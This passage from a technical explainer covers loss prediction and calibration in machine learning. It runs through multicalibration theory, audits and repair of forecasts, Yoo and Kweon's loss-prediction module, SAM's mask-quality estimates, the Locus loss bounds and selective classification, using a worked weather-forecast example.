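You can also use a good loss predictor to work out how much to correct the forecast. The true expected loss differs from the self-estimate by $(p^*-p)H'(p)$, so dividing the difference by the slope $H'(p)$ gives the forecast error $p^*-p$. This is $-0.08/(-0.4)=0.2$ with a west wind and $0.08/(-0.4)=-0.2$ with an east wind. The result is unreliable near a blind spot, because dividing by a slope close to zero magnifies small mistakes in the loss predictor.

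Most predictors need more than one correction, because each one changes the forecasts and may create new violations. Gollakota and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with 50% for every input, searches for a witness, moves the forecasts by $\alpha/2$ times the witness's weights, and repeats until the search fails. Every move lowers the mean squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities by at least $\alpha^2/4$. That distance starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below zero, so the procedure stops after at most $4/\alpha^2$ moves, or 400 if $\alpha$ is 0.1. Each correction lowers the loss, but *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the corrections also make the predictor more complex, because it has to include every function the search has added.

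### What information the loss predictor has

Whether a loss predictor can have an advantage depends on its information. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish several levels and match each with a form of calibration:

| Information available to the loss predictor | What an advantage implies |
|---|---|
| The forecast only | The predictor is not calibrated |
| The forecast and the predictor's inputs | It is not multicalibrated for groups defined by those inputs |
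| Also the predictor's internal representations | It is not calibrated within groups defined by what it computes on the way to the forecast |
| Also outside information | It is not calibrated within groups defined by facts it never had |

At the first level, suppose it rains on only 60% of the days with a 70% forecast. The average loss on those days is 0.25, so a loss predictor that gives 0.25 has an advantage of $0.04^2=0.0016$ over the self-estimate of 0.21. No first-level loss predictor can beat the calibrated forecaster's self-estimate, because 0.21 is already the best single number for all 200 days.

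Internal representations are the numbers a neural network computes before its final output. A loss predictor with enough computing power could in principle recompute them from the inputs, so they add no information. But the loss predictor is often much smaller than the predictor, and the representations then give it results it could not compute itself.

More computing power cannot make up for missing outside information. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a network trained on X-rays from several hospitals to screen for a disease. One hospital that uses it also has its doctors' observations and the patients' histories. The network may be multicalibrated for very complicated groups defined by the image and still be miscalibrated for a simple group defined by the history. The hospital can then predict the network's loss better than it could from the network's own probabilities, and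 can also improve those probabilities.

The third level covers networks with two heads, which are output layers that share the rest of the network, one for the label and one for the loss. In classification, the theorem implies that after training, either the loss head is hardly better than the self-estimate, which takes no extra computation, or the difference between them shows that the prediction head is miscalibrated. In a well-trained network the loss head should have little advantage, so a large advantage is evidence of unfinished training.

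Despite the theorem, the loss head might still help during training by exposing regions where the forecasts are wrong. Gollakota and colleagues compare this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce fake images while another, the discriminator, learns to spot them. The discriminator is useful throughout training, although the aim is for it to do no better than guessing by the end. And in tasks such as image segmentation, the model may not supply a self-estimate for the loss head to duplicate.

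### Many losses at once

If a predictor has many users, each with a different loss, training a loss predictor for every one of them takes a lot of compute. It would be more convenient to have one predictor whose self-estimates are hard to beat under every loss. The left-hand inequality applies to each loss separately, so if $\mathcal{C}$ contains the weight functions for every loss in a collection, no loss predictor in $\mathcal{F}$ has an advantage above $2\,\mathrm{MCE}(\mathcal{C},p)$ under any of those losses.

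The collection may even be infinite. Gollakota and colleagues consider all proper losses between 0 and 1 that change no faster than the forecast does. (Squared loss qualifies once halved.) There are infinitely many slopes $H'$ for these losses, but about $2/\varepsilon$ fixed functions are enough to approximate them all to within $\varepsilon$. The repair procedure therefore only has to check products of a loss predictor and one of these fixed functions. It uses a search routine that finds a function in $\mathcal{F}$ correlated with the remaining errors whenever some function in $\mathcal{F}$ has a correlation of at least $\alpha$. With high probability, the final advantage is at most $16\alpha+4\varepsilon$ for every loss in the collection.

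This proves that such a predictor can be learned, but the bound on the number of corrections is large. To guarantee an advantage below 0.01, with the error split evenly between the two terms, $\alpha$ has to be about 0.0003. The bound of $4/\alpha^2$ is then 41 million corrections, though far fewer may be enough on real data.

A predictor can also serve many users well and still mislead them about their losses. An *omnipredictor* gives forecasts that let each user choose actions for their own loss and do about as well as with any rule in a benchmark class. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that an omnipredictor's average forecast can differ by 25 percentage points from the overall frequency of the label. Suppose it rains on half of all days, in a pattern too complicated for any benchmark rule to exploit, and a forecaster says 100%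 on every wet day and 50% on every dry day. Under every proper loss, this forecaster does at least as well as one who always says 50%. But the average forecast is 75%, and a user who takes an umbrella on the 50% days expects to lose 0.05 each time but loses 0.10, because all those days are dry.

Casacuberta and colleagues contrast this with a stricter condition, loss outcome indistinguishability. It requires the gap in average loss between the predictor and each benchmark rule to stay nearly the same when labels drawn from the forecasts replace the real ones. Suppose one benchmark rule is a neutral action, whose loss is the same for either label. Replacing the labels can then change the gap only by changing the predictor's own loss. The condition therefore ensures that the average self-estimate is nearly right, which good decisions alone do not guarantee.

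### The experiments

Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on two public data sets, one on credit-card customers who may default and one on a bank's marketing campaign. They adopted the set-up from *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), a study by Hansen, Devic and colleagues of whether ordinary models need this kind of repair. The set-up uses features such as occupation, education and gender to define 13 subgroups in the credit data and 15 in the marketing data.

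Gollakota and colleagues trained six kinds of base model: naive Bayes, support vector machines, decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and a small neural network. They then used four kinds of regression to predict each base model's squared loss from the inputs and the forecast. They measured multicalibration error as the largest smoothed ECE among the subgroups.

The loss predictors had a larger advantage over base models with a larger multicalibration error, across the different kinds of regression. How the advantage varied across subgroups depended on the base model's overall calibration. For naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees, it was larger on subgroups with a larger calibration error. For logistic regression, random forests and the neural network, it was negligible on every subgroup.

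Gollakota and colleagues call the correlation robust, but they show it only in two plots, without correlation coefficients. Each data set has only six base models, and the subgroup points are not independent, since many share a base model and some of the same customers. The paper lists decision trees among the models that tend to be well calibrated when it describes the set-up, but among the poorly calibrated ones in the results. The experiments also measure error differently from the theorem, using only subgroups chosen in advance and not weighting errors by the slope. They therefore support the general direction of the link, but the inequalities rest on the proof.

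Hansen and colleagues ran about 40,000 experiments on eight data sets and found that models that are calibrated without correction tend to be relatively multicalibrated too. This fits the negligible advantages for logistic regression and random forests. A model that had the wind as an input would then rarely err like the weather forecaster, who is perfectly calibrated overall but badly wrong for each wind. Such errors seem more likely when the inputs leave out something important, or when the model is used on data unlike its training data.

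### Using the theorem as an audit

Because loss prediction is ordinary regression, the theorem gives a practical way to check someone else's predictor with standard software:

1. Collect labelled examples that played no part in training the predictor, and divide them into a fitting set and a test set.
2. Choose a proper loss. For every example, compute the loss and the self-estimate.
3. On the fitting set, train a regression that predicts the loss from the input and the forecast.
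4. On the test set, compute the advantage and its standard error.
5. If the advantage is clearly positive, look at the inputs where the regression and the self-estimate differ most.
6. Repair the forecasts there, and repeat the audit with new data and with a loss that has a different blind spot.

The separate test set is essential because a flexible regression will nearly always beat the self-estimate on the examples it was fitted to. The sign of the difference in step 5 shows how the forecast is miscalibrated. Under squared loss, the forecast is too close to 0 or 1 if the regression predicts a larger loss than the self-estimate, and too close to 50% if the regression predicts a smaller one.

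The number of test examples depends on how much the advantage varies from one example to the next. In the weather example, the squared error of the self-estimate minus that of the loss predictor takes four values:

| Day | Difference in squared error | Share of all days |
|---|---|---|
| West wind, wet | 0.0128 | 45% |
| West wind, dry | −0.0512 | 5% |
| East wind, wet | −0.0256 | 25% |
| East wind, dry | 0.0384 | 25% |

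The advantage has a mean of 0.0064 and a standard deviation of 0.0264, about four times as large. With $n$ test days the standard error is $0.0264/\sqrt{n}$, so the mean is two standard errors above zero when $n$ is about 70. With 70 days, an auditor has only an even chance of measuring an advantage more than two standard errors above zero. With about 150 days, the chance is roughly 84%. These figures assume that the regression has already learned the two correct losses, which takes further labelled days.

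Testing the witness takes less data than testing the advantage. The advantage formula, $2\,\mathbb{E}[\delta r]-\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]$, subtracts a term that does not depend on the labels, which in the example halves the signal without reducing the noise. If the auditor instead averages $\delta r$ over the test days, the average is two standard errors above zero after about 17 days. This test also detects a loss predictor that exaggerates, such as the one with 0.01 and 0.41, whose advantage is negative.

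A single loss is not enough for step 6. An audit with the café owner's loss (squared loss plus 0.4 on every wet day) would find no advantage, because its blind spot is at 70%. Squared loss and log loss are a poor pair because both have their blind spot at 50%. Squared loss and the café owner's loss work better together, because at every forecast at least one of their slopes is 0.2 or more in size.

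An auditor could instead train a new model to predict the label from the input and the forecast. In the weather example, this is the same test in different units. The new model would forecast 90% and 50%, its squared loss would be 0.04 lower, and the day-to-day standard deviation would be 0.165, so the ratio of the improvement to the standard deviation is unchanged. The two methods differ when forecasts vary. Regression on the loss gives more weight to forecast errors where the slope is steep, which is where they most distort the chosen loss, so it suits an auditor concerned with one particular loss. Predicting the label is better for finding every kind of miscalibration, because it can detect miscalibration at any forecast.

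### Repair in practice

Engineers at Meta use regression on the label to repair forecasts on a large scale. Their method, described in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that remain after the earlier ones. The trees receive the inputs and the current forecast, so a tree can split the data by wind and by forecast at once, and nobody has to list the groups in advance. The corrected forecasts become an input for the next round. The process stops before the log loss on held-out data starts to rise, and if the first round doesn't help, the original forecasts stay unchanged.

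Overfitting is a particular danger when forecasts are near 0 or 1. A tree may isolate a few examples with very low forecasts that happen to share the label 0 and push their forecasts to zero. The method prevents this by requiring a minimum total of $p(1-p)$ in each final branch. That total is the squared loss that the current forecasts imply for those examples, so a branch of very confident forecasts needs many more examples.

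In live comparisons, this method did significantly better than Platt scaling, a standard recalibration that uses only the model's score, on 24 of 27 models. On more than 120 other models, it improved log loss in 88.7% of cases and ECE in 86.0%. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include loss estimates. But the gain over Platt scaling, which cannot reduce the grouping loss, suggests that many of these models were miscalibrated on groups that could be identified from their inputs.

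In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) work out how flexible the regression must be for this kind of repair. If it can only add a multiple of some function of the input to every forecast, the final forecasts will have the right average in each group but may still be wrong at particular forecast values. To achieve multicalibration, the regression must also be able to restrict a correction to inputs whose current forecast lies in a given interval. Even then, the guarantee applies only after the final forecasts are rounded to a limited set of values.

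They also ask whether repair is worth the labelled data it uses, which could have gone into training the original model. They cite Hansen and colleagues, who found that on some tasks simple isotonic regression gave better multicalibration than setting data aside for an explicit repair. An audit also needs labels, but it can show that a repair is unnecessary.

### What an unsuccessful search means

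The forecasts can still be wrong even if no loss predictor in $\mathcal{F}$ has an advantage, because the left-hand inequality only limits the advantage of loss predictors in that class. For example, an auditor who had recorded only the weekday would find no advantage in the weather forecaster's case. The guarantee also depends on the search routine. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) stresses that the class of functions an auditor searches during training may differ from the class for which the final predictor is multicalibrated, though earlier work often assumed they were the same.

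The two inequalities also leave a wide gap, so the size of an advantage is only a rough guide to the size of the miscalibration. If the best advantage is 0.01 in both $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{F}'$, the multicalibration error could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.1. Neither bound is needlessly loose. A loss predictor that gives 0.209 and 0.211 for the two winds has a witness of 0.00008, barely more than half its advantage of 0.000159. The construction in the second half of the proof, however, works for any difference $\delta$ between −1 and 1. If $\delta$ is −1 on west-wind days and 1 on east-wind days, $\mathbb{E}[\delta r]$ is 0.08, and the construction gives a loss predictor with 0.13 and 0.29, whose advantage is exactly $0.08^2$.

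Finding a witness can take a lot of computation in a rich class. Gollakota and colleagues conclude that predicting the loss is no easier than auditing for multicalibration and not much harder, but they don't settle how hard auditing is. Okoroafor studies the difficulty of auditing under a common definition of multicalibration error, which adds up the size of a group's error at each forecast value so that a positive error at 30% cannot cancel a negative error at 70%. To estimate this error for a predictor with $m$ different forecast values, his method runs an optimisation over the class of groups once for every combination of signs. That takes $2^m$ runs, or about a million for 20 values. He also proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient method can even approximate the error for every class. This hardness holds even for some classes in which a single optimisation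 is fast.

The weight functions in the theorem are easier to search, because each loss predictor determines the signs of its weights. Finding the best witness takes only two optimisations over $\mathcal{F}$, one to maximise $\mathbb{E}[(f-H(p))\,r]$ and one to minimise it. But this covers Okoroafor's stricter error only if $\mathcal{F}$ contains functions that change sign from one forecast value to the next, and then each optimisation may become hard.

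Learning a multicalibrated predictor from scratch can be easier than measuring the error of an existing one. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) shows that, for finite collections of groups that are not too large, about $1/\varepsilon^3$ labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to learn a predictor with error at most $\varepsilon$ that always gives the same forecast for the same input. No method can succeed with substantially fewer. An error of 0.1 therefore takes on the order of a thousand examples, and an error of 0.01 takes a million. Okoroafor shows that when an algorithm can access a large class only through an optimisation routine, it needs roughly $d/\varepsilon^3$ examples, where $d$ measures the richness of the class. A customer with few labels can therefore rule out large errors on simple groups, but not small errors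 on complicated ones.

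## Training a separate loss predictor

An auditor who trains a loss predictor to find miscalibrated groups can discard it after repairing the forecasts. Many engineers instead run a loss predictor alongside the model to choose which examples to label, which outputs to keep or which cases to pass to a person. The predictor then has to work on unlabelled inputs, and its accuracy depends largely on the losses it was trained on.

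### Which losses to learn from

The basic method, as in an audit, is to fit a second model by regression to the base model's losses on labelled examples, using whatever information will be available later. Each loss depends partly on chance, but a regression that minimises squared error averages over similar inputs, so it learns the expected loss.

The loss predictor must be trained on examples that the base model did not train on. Suppose a forecaster looks up the most similar day on record, always one with the same wind, and forecasts its weather with certainty. For a day already on record, the most similar day is the day itself, so the loss is always zero, and a loss predictor fitted to these losses would give zero for every input. On a new day, the forecast is wrong whenever the weather differs from that of the matched day. If the chance of rain is 90% with a west wind and 50% with an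 east wind, the forecast is wrong on 18% of new west-wind days and 50% of new east-wind days, with a squared loss of 1 each time. The self-estimate doesn't help, since it is zero for any certain forecast. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly has the same problem in a milder form.

The usual remedy is to set labelled examples aside. If there are too few to spare, five copies of the base model can each train on a different four-fifths of the data, and each copy's losses on the remaining fifth become the loss predictor's training targets. These losses tend to be slightly higher than the final model's losses on new examples, because the final model trains on all the data.

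### Learning which of two losses is larger

Gollakota and colleagues trace loss prediction in this explicit sense to Yoo and Kweon's *Learning Loss for Active Learning* (2019). In active learning, developers start with a small labelled set and repeatedly choose which other examples to pay annotators to label. Yoo and Kweon wanted a selection method that would suit any task, so they predicted the loss, since every deep network is trained with one.

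A small module attached to the network predicts its loss from the outputs of several intermediate layers. The module averages each layer's output over the image, reduces it to 128 numbers, and combines the results from all the layers into a single predicted loss. Making the module deeper or wider changed little.

The module trains together with the network and on the same labelled images, so its targets keep moving: the losses shrink as the network improves. If the module minimises squared error, it mostly learns to follow the falling level. Yoo and Kweon tried this, and the images it picked led to worse results than earlier methods. Their solution ignores the level and compares images in pairs. If images $i$ and $j$ have losses $l_i$ and $l_j$ and predicted losses $\hat l_i$ and $\hat l_j$, the module's penalty is

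$$\max\big(0,\; \xi - s\,(\hat l_i-\hat l_j)\big),$$

where $s$ is 1 if $l_i>l_j$ and −1 otherwise. The penalty is zero if the image with the larger loss gets the higher prediction by a margin of at least $\xi$, which they set to 1. Adding the same amount to every prediction changes nothing, so the falling level no longer matters.

However, the output has no units, so it can rank images for labelling but can't show whether the expected loss on a scan exceeds the price of a second opinion. The ranking can also differ from a ranking by expected loss. Suppose one input has a loss of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, while another always has a loss of 0.5. The first has twice the expected loss, but the second has the larger loss in nine comparisons out of ten, so ranking the second higher minimizes the average penalty. That order is wrong for someone who mainly fears rare, large mistakes.

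In the experiments, each network started with 1,000 randomly chosen labelled examples, and every round added the 1,000 with the highest predicted loss. The comparison methods chose at random, by the entropy of the network's output, or by core-set selection, which looks for examples that together represent the whole pool. After the last round the scores were:

| Task | Random | Core-set | Entropy | Predicted loss |
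|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying small photographs (accuracy, %) | 87.64 | 90.10 | 90.59 | 91.01 |
| Detecting objects (mean average precision, %) | 71.17 | 71.71 | 72.22 | 73.38 |
| Locating body joints (joints placed correctly, %) | 78.62 | 79.85 | 78.99 | 80.46 |

Only the first row compares the module with a true self-estimate. The classifier trains on log loss, for which entropy is the self-estimate, and the module beats entropy there by 0.42 points, a lead Yoo and Kweon call marginal. The module's lead is clearer in the other two tasks, where entropy is an improvised measure of uncertainty. In object detection, entropy covers the category of each object but not the position of its box. The joint-locating network outputs maps of where each joint might be and trains on squared error, so Yoo and Kweon had to turn the maps into probabilities before they could compute an entropy. In that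 task, the predicted loss had a correlation of 0.68 with the real loss, compared with 0.45 for entropy.

On new images, the module correctly picked the image with the larger loss in 91% of pairs for classification, about 75% for joints and about 70% for detection. A ranking learned from training losses can therefore carry over to new inputs, even though the level of those losses does not. The gains in the table measure this ability less directly. Training on the module's errors also changes the network during the first part of each run, so some of the improvement may come from training the two together rather than from the choice of images.

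Later systems dealt with the moving target in different ways. *Learning to Rank for Active Learning: A Listwise Approach* (2020) also uses ranking but compares whole lists of examples rather than pairs. In *Mask-guided sample selection for Semi-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2020), a network learns to estimate the quality of its own object outlines only after the loss on those outlines has converged. *Loss Prediction* (2021), on speech recognition, reports that joint training failed to converge when it combined losses of different sizes. A smoothed absolute error, which limits the influence of very large mistakes, solved the problem without comparing pairs.

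### A quality score for image masks

The usual measure of success in image segmentation is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that the predicted and true masks share divided by the number in at least one of them. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which produces a mask when a user clicks on a point in a photograph.

SAM's per-pixel probabilities don't determine the expected IoU, which also depends on whether the pixels are right or wrong together. Suppose a user clicks on a shirt that covers 100 pixels. SAM outlines the shirt and gives each of the wearer's other 100 pixels a 25% chance of belonging to the intended object. If those pixels varied independently, about 25 of them would belong, and the IoU would be about 100/125, or 0.80. But the user means either the shirt or the whole person, so either all of those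 pixels belong or none do. The IoU is then 1 with a probability of 75% and 0.5 with a probability of 25%, for an average of 0.875. The individual probabilities may also be unreliable. *BALD-SAM* (2026) notes that SAM's binary mask output is not a calibrated probability.

SAM has a separate output that estimates the IoU of each mask. For an ambiguous click, the model proposes three masks, typically a whole object, a part and a smaller part, and ranks them by estimated IoU.

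The estimates also helped build the training data. Mintun and colleagues prompted SAM with a grid of 32 by 32 points on each of 11 million photographs. They kept the masks that had a high estimated IoU and hardly changed when the probability threshold moved slightly, and removed duplicates. This produced nearly all of the 1.1 billion masks in the dataset. When professional annotators corrected every mask in 500 random images, 94% of the masks had an IoU above 90% with the corrected version. That figure reflects all the filters together, and the annotators started from the masks they were checking, which probably raised the agreement.

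Choosing among the three masks is a harder test of the estimates. On 23 data sets with a single click per object, SAM's top-ranked mask matched the annotation better than a strong earlier tool, RITM, on 16. When Mintun and colleagues used the annotation to pick the best of the three masks, SAM beat RITM on all 23. No estimate could close the whole gap, because the annotation records only one of several valid objects. But *SAMRefiner* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the estimates, since SAM did not train specifically on the objects a given user wants. It retrains the IoU output with a pairwise penalty much like Yoo and Kweon's, guided only by each candidate's overlap with a rough existing mask. This overlap is too inaccurate to be a regression target but often good enough to rank the candidates.

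*UncertainSAM* (2025) compares SAM's own score with several entropy-based scores and a trained uncertainty output, using each to decide which masks to correct first. With the smallest model, the trained output beat SAM's score in every comparison. It also beat the best entropy-based score in most comparisons, though usually by less than one point. A single score for a whole mask can't show where the mask is wrong, so *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) estimates uncertainty for each pixel. It warns that the learned link between uncertainty and error often weakens on unfamiliar kinds of images.

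### An upper bound on the loss

An estimate of the expected loss doesn't show how bad a prediction might be. Barreto, de Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, estimate the whole distribution of the loss at each input and use it to set an upper bound:

1. Take labelled examples that the base model has not seen, compute its loss on each, and divide them into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a model that outputs a distribution of the loss for any input.
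3. For each example in the second half, find the percentile of its predicted distribution at which the actual loss falls.
4. Choose a failure rate $\alpha$, say 10%, and find the percentile level that 90% of these examples do not exceed.
5. For a new input $x$, the bound $U(x)$ is the loss at that level of its predicted distribution.

If the predicted distributions are right, the level in step 4 is close to the 90th percentile. If they are too narrow, the level might be the 96th percentile, which the bound then uses for every input.

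The loss on a new input is at most $U(x)$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, however poor the model in step 2 is. The proof uses only the order of the percentiles. If the second half has 99 examples and $\alpha$ is 10%, the level in step 4 is the 90th smallest of their percentiles. The new example's percentile is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

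A user with a tolerance $\tau$ accepts a prediction if $U(x)\le\tau$ and flags it otherwise. If an accepted prediction has a loss above $\tau$, its loss is also above the bound $U(x)$, which happens at most 10% of the time. So at most 10% of all inputs are both accepted and over the tolerance.

In one of the paper's examples, a house sold for \$150,000 when the model had predicted about \$338,000. The estimated standard deviation of the price, given the house's features, was only \$17,000. The bound on the error was \$189,000, above the tolerance of \$70,000, so the rule flagged the prediction.

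The guarantee holds on average over all inputs, and it can fail badly for some of them. The forecaster who says 70% every day has a squared loss of 0.09 on 70% of days. A bound of 0.09 for every day therefore satisfies the guarantee with $\alpha$ at 30%, although it fails on half of the east-wind days. Barreto and colleagues prove that the bound becomes right for each input as the amount of data grows, but only if the model in step 2 converges to the true distribution of the loss. New inputs must also come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

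The guarantee also doesn't limit the failure rate among accepted predictions. If $\alpha$ is 10% and the rule accepts 20% of inputs, as many as half of the accepted predictions could exceed the tolerance. Barreto and colleagues offer a second procedure that limits this rate with a chosen level of confidence. By their formula, certifying a failure rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence takes about 5,800 further labelled examples, even if none of them exceeds the tolerance. The largest validation set in their experiments has 5,400. They note that a sharper proof would lower the requirement.

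The experiments covered 13 regression data sets. The base model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and the tolerance was set so that 30% of all losses exceeded it. With $\alpha$ at 10%, the basic rule accepted few cases. Its median acceptance rate was zero on four data sets in every version, and on house prices it accepted only 12% to 16%.

Barreto and colleagues then adjusted the threshold to accept about 70% of inputs and compared the bound with an estimate of the label's variance from a separate network. They report substantially lower rates of large losses on every data set. On one of them, though, the rates were 29.0% for the variance and between 28.6% and 29.3% for the versions of Locus, which is no real difference. The acceptance rates did not match either, and this exaggerates some of the gains:

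| Data set and score | Accepted | Large losses among accepted | Large losses among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, variance | 80.8% | 26.6% | 44% |
| House prices, Locus | 71.3% | 18.8% | 58% |
| Wave energy, variance | 88.1% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Wave energy, Locus | 70.3% | 8.8% | 80% |

(The last column follows from the overall rate of 30%. It is approximate, because the other figures are medians over 30 runs.)

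On house prices, Locus ranked the risks better than the variance did, because it flagged more predictions and a larger share of them were bad. On the wave-energy data, the variance accepted 88.1% of inputs, and 23.0% of those had bad predictions. No score that accepts that many inputs could have brought the rate below 20.5%, so the variance did nearly as well as it could. Locus probably still ranked the inputs better, since it flagged two and a half times as many and nearly the same share of them were bad, but its lower rate of 8.8% among accepted inputs comes largely from flagging more.

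The variance estimate is also not the random forest's own self-estimate, and the paper includes no comparison with entropy.

### When to improve the predictor instead

When there are only two labels, anyone who can improve on a predictor's estimate of its own loss can also improve its forecast. Whether a separate loss predictor is worth keeping therefore depends on what prevents us from correcting the forecast.

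If the base model is too crude or badly calibrated, usually nothing prevents improving it directly. Barreto and colleagues illustrate this with a linear regression fitted to curved data. Its errors are large in places where the outcomes hardly vary, so the variance of the label is low there while the bound on the loss is high. A more flexible regression would remove those errors. Gollakota and colleagues likewise found that loss predictors beat the self-estimate mainly for base models that recalibration or retraining should improve. A loss predictor makes sense in these cases if the model has to stay as it is, for instance because a regulator approved it in its present form. Otherwise the labelled data may be more useful for improving the base model. Barreto and colleagues used 40% of their examples to train the forest and another 40% for the loss bound, and they don't test how much the extra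 data would have improved the forest.

A separate loss predictor can improve on a model's self-estimate by using information the model lacks. Suppose a hospital uses an outside company's X-ray model and also has its patients' histories, which the model does not use. The model gives a group of patients a 20% chance of disease. A quarter of them have had the disease before and have a true chance of 50%, while the rest have a true chance of 10%. The forecast is calibrated, and its self-estimate under squared loss is 0.16. A loss predictor that uses the histories would learn the true expected losses, which are 0.34 for patients who have had the disease before and 0.10 for the others. The hospital could then send the first group to a specialist.

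But the hospital could use the same records to change the forecasts to 50% and 10%. The average loss would then fall from 0.16 to 0.13 before any specialist looked at a scan. The hospital could still use the new self-estimates, 0.25 and 0.09, to identify the patients with a previous illness. It doesn't need access to the company's network, because it can adjust the output.

Correcting the forecast becomes much harder with many labels. If the model names one of fifty diseases, the patients' histories may show that it is often wrong about those who have had surgery, without showing which disease they have. Predicting the error rate requires one number per patient, whereas correcting the forecast requires a probability for each disease. A hospital with a few hundred labelled cases might have enough data to predict the error rate but not to correct the forecast.

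A stronger outside model can also supply the missing information. Gollakota and colleagues cite work that diagnoses an image classifier's failures with the help of CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions. If the stronger model can do the task itself, it should normally replace the classifier, since keeping both saves little compute when the loss predictor already runs the stronger model on every input. Keeping both makes more sense when the stronger model has learned about images in general but not about the task. A few labelled failures may then be enough to learn where the classifier goes wrong, but too few to train a replacement.

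Estimating the quality of a mask or another complex output may be much easier than improving it. *Towards Ground-truth-free Evaluation of Any Segmentation in Medical Images* (2024) trains a companion to SAM that takes a medical image and a proposed mask and estimates how well the mask would match an expert's. A doctor can use a low estimate as a sign to check the mask, but it doesn't show which pixels to change. If the segmentation model proposes several masks, the software can improve the result by keeping the one with the highest estimate. SAM proposes three masks and ranks them, so better estimates could improve its result by at most the difference in quality between its top-ranked mask and the best of the three.

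## Deciding when to abstain or hand an input over

A forecaster who may decline to answer on half of the 200 days needs only to rank the days by risk of error. The forecaster who says 70% every day cannot rank them, even after recalibration, and so must choose days at random. The prediction of rain is then right on 70% of the days answered. Answering only on west-wind days would raise that to 90%.

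The sizes of the estimated losses matter, as well as their order, when abstaining carries a penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0.2 for asking for a second opinion, which is always right. A forecaster who says 99% with a west wind and 90% with an east wind ranks the estimated losses correctly, but expects a loss of at most 0.1 and so never asks. The average penalty is 0.30. Asking only on east-wind days would reduce it to 0.15.

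### The gap to a perfect ordering

*Coverage* is the share of inputs that a classifier answers, and its accuracy on those inputs usually rises as coverage falls. Rabanser and Papernot compare this accuracy with a benchmark in which the classifier answers all the inputs it gets right before any that it gets wrong. If its accuracy on all inputs is $a$, the benchmark is 100% up to a coverage of $a$, and $a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. The difference between the benchmark and the actual accuracy is the *selective classification gap*. For the 200 days:

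| Days answered | Random order | West-wind days first | Right predictions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 70% | 76.7% | 93.3% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Only a forecaster who knew the weather in advance could match the last column. A forecaster who knows only the wind can do no better than the second-to-last column, so part of the gap is due to chance.

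Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

- *Label noise* is the error rate that even the best possible predictions would have on the answered inputs.
- *Model limits* are the further errors the classifier makes there because it falls short of the best predictions.
- *Ranking error* is the accuracy lost by answering the wrong inputs. It compares the answered inputs with an equal number on which the classifier is most likely to be right.
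- *Sampling error* comes from measuring on a finite test set of $n$ examples, and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.
- *Shift and imperfect training* cover new inputs that differ from the old ones and training that stops short of the best fit.

Choosing the threshold on a finite sample adds a little more error. If an engineer uses 100 examples to find the threshold that accepts half the inputs, the share accepted in use will typically be off by about 5 percentage points.

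The terms do not add up to the gap. At 50% coverage, the forecaster who answers at random has a gap of 0.30, but label noise of 0.30 and ranking error of 0.20 add up to 0.50. The sum is too large because the poor ranking includes noisy east-wind days among the answered ones, and their extra noise counts in both terms. Measuring label noise on the days that the best ranking would choose gives an exact split, $0.10+0.20=0.30$.

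The printed formula for model limits also needs correcting. It compares the chance that a prediction is right with the chance that the label is 1, and the two are equal whenever the classifier predicts a 1. The term is therefore zero for a classifier that predicts rain on days with a 10% chance of it, and the bound can fail. The bound holds if the term instead measures how much less likely the prediction is to be right than the best prediction, which is 80 percentage points here. The list is still a useful guide to where a gap may come from, but its terms don't give each source's share of the gap.

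To study the causes one at a time, Rabanser and Papernot used an artificial problem called two moons, in which two interlocking crescents of points carry different labels. Accuracy fell further below the benchmark as they spread the crescents into each other at four levels of noise. It came closer when they replaced logistic regression with a small neural network. On photographs, larger networks had smaller gaps, both for 100 classes of everyday objects and for 196 models of car. Accuracy was also lower on images whose human annotators disagreed more. (Disagreement is an imperfect measure of noise, since people may also disagree about an image that is merely difficult.)

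### Does calibration help?

Studies disagree about whether calibration improves abstention. According to Rabanser and Papernot, Zhu and colleagues argued in 2022 that calibration may make abstention worse, while Galil and colleagues found in 2023 that temperature scaling can improve it. Temperature scaling divides all of a network's logits by one number $T$ before converting them to probabilities. How each method affects the ranking of inputs by confidence explains much of this disagreement.

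Adjusting a model's confidence scores without changing their order doesn't affect which inputs it abstains on at a fixed abstention rate. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) illustrates this with two simulated models that make the same predictions. On each input, the chance $q$ of being right is a random number between 0 and 1. One model reports $q$ as its confidence, and the other reports $0.9+0.1q$. Their expected calibration errors are 0.02 and 0.45 respectively, but their confidence scores separate right predictions from wrong ones equally well.

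With two labels, temperature scaling also keeps the order. With three or more it may not, as Rabanser and Papernot show with two inputs:

| | Probabilities at $T=1$ | Probabilities at $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.411, 0.294, 0.294 |
| Second input | 0.512, 0.463, 0.025 | 0.428, 0.414, 0.158 |

At $T=1$ the classifier is more confident about the first input, and at $T=3$ it is more confident about the second. Raising the temperature moves probability towards the unlikely labels. The first input has two moderately likely alternatives to the top label, and both gain probability, whereas the second has one strong alternative whose probability can't rise much further.

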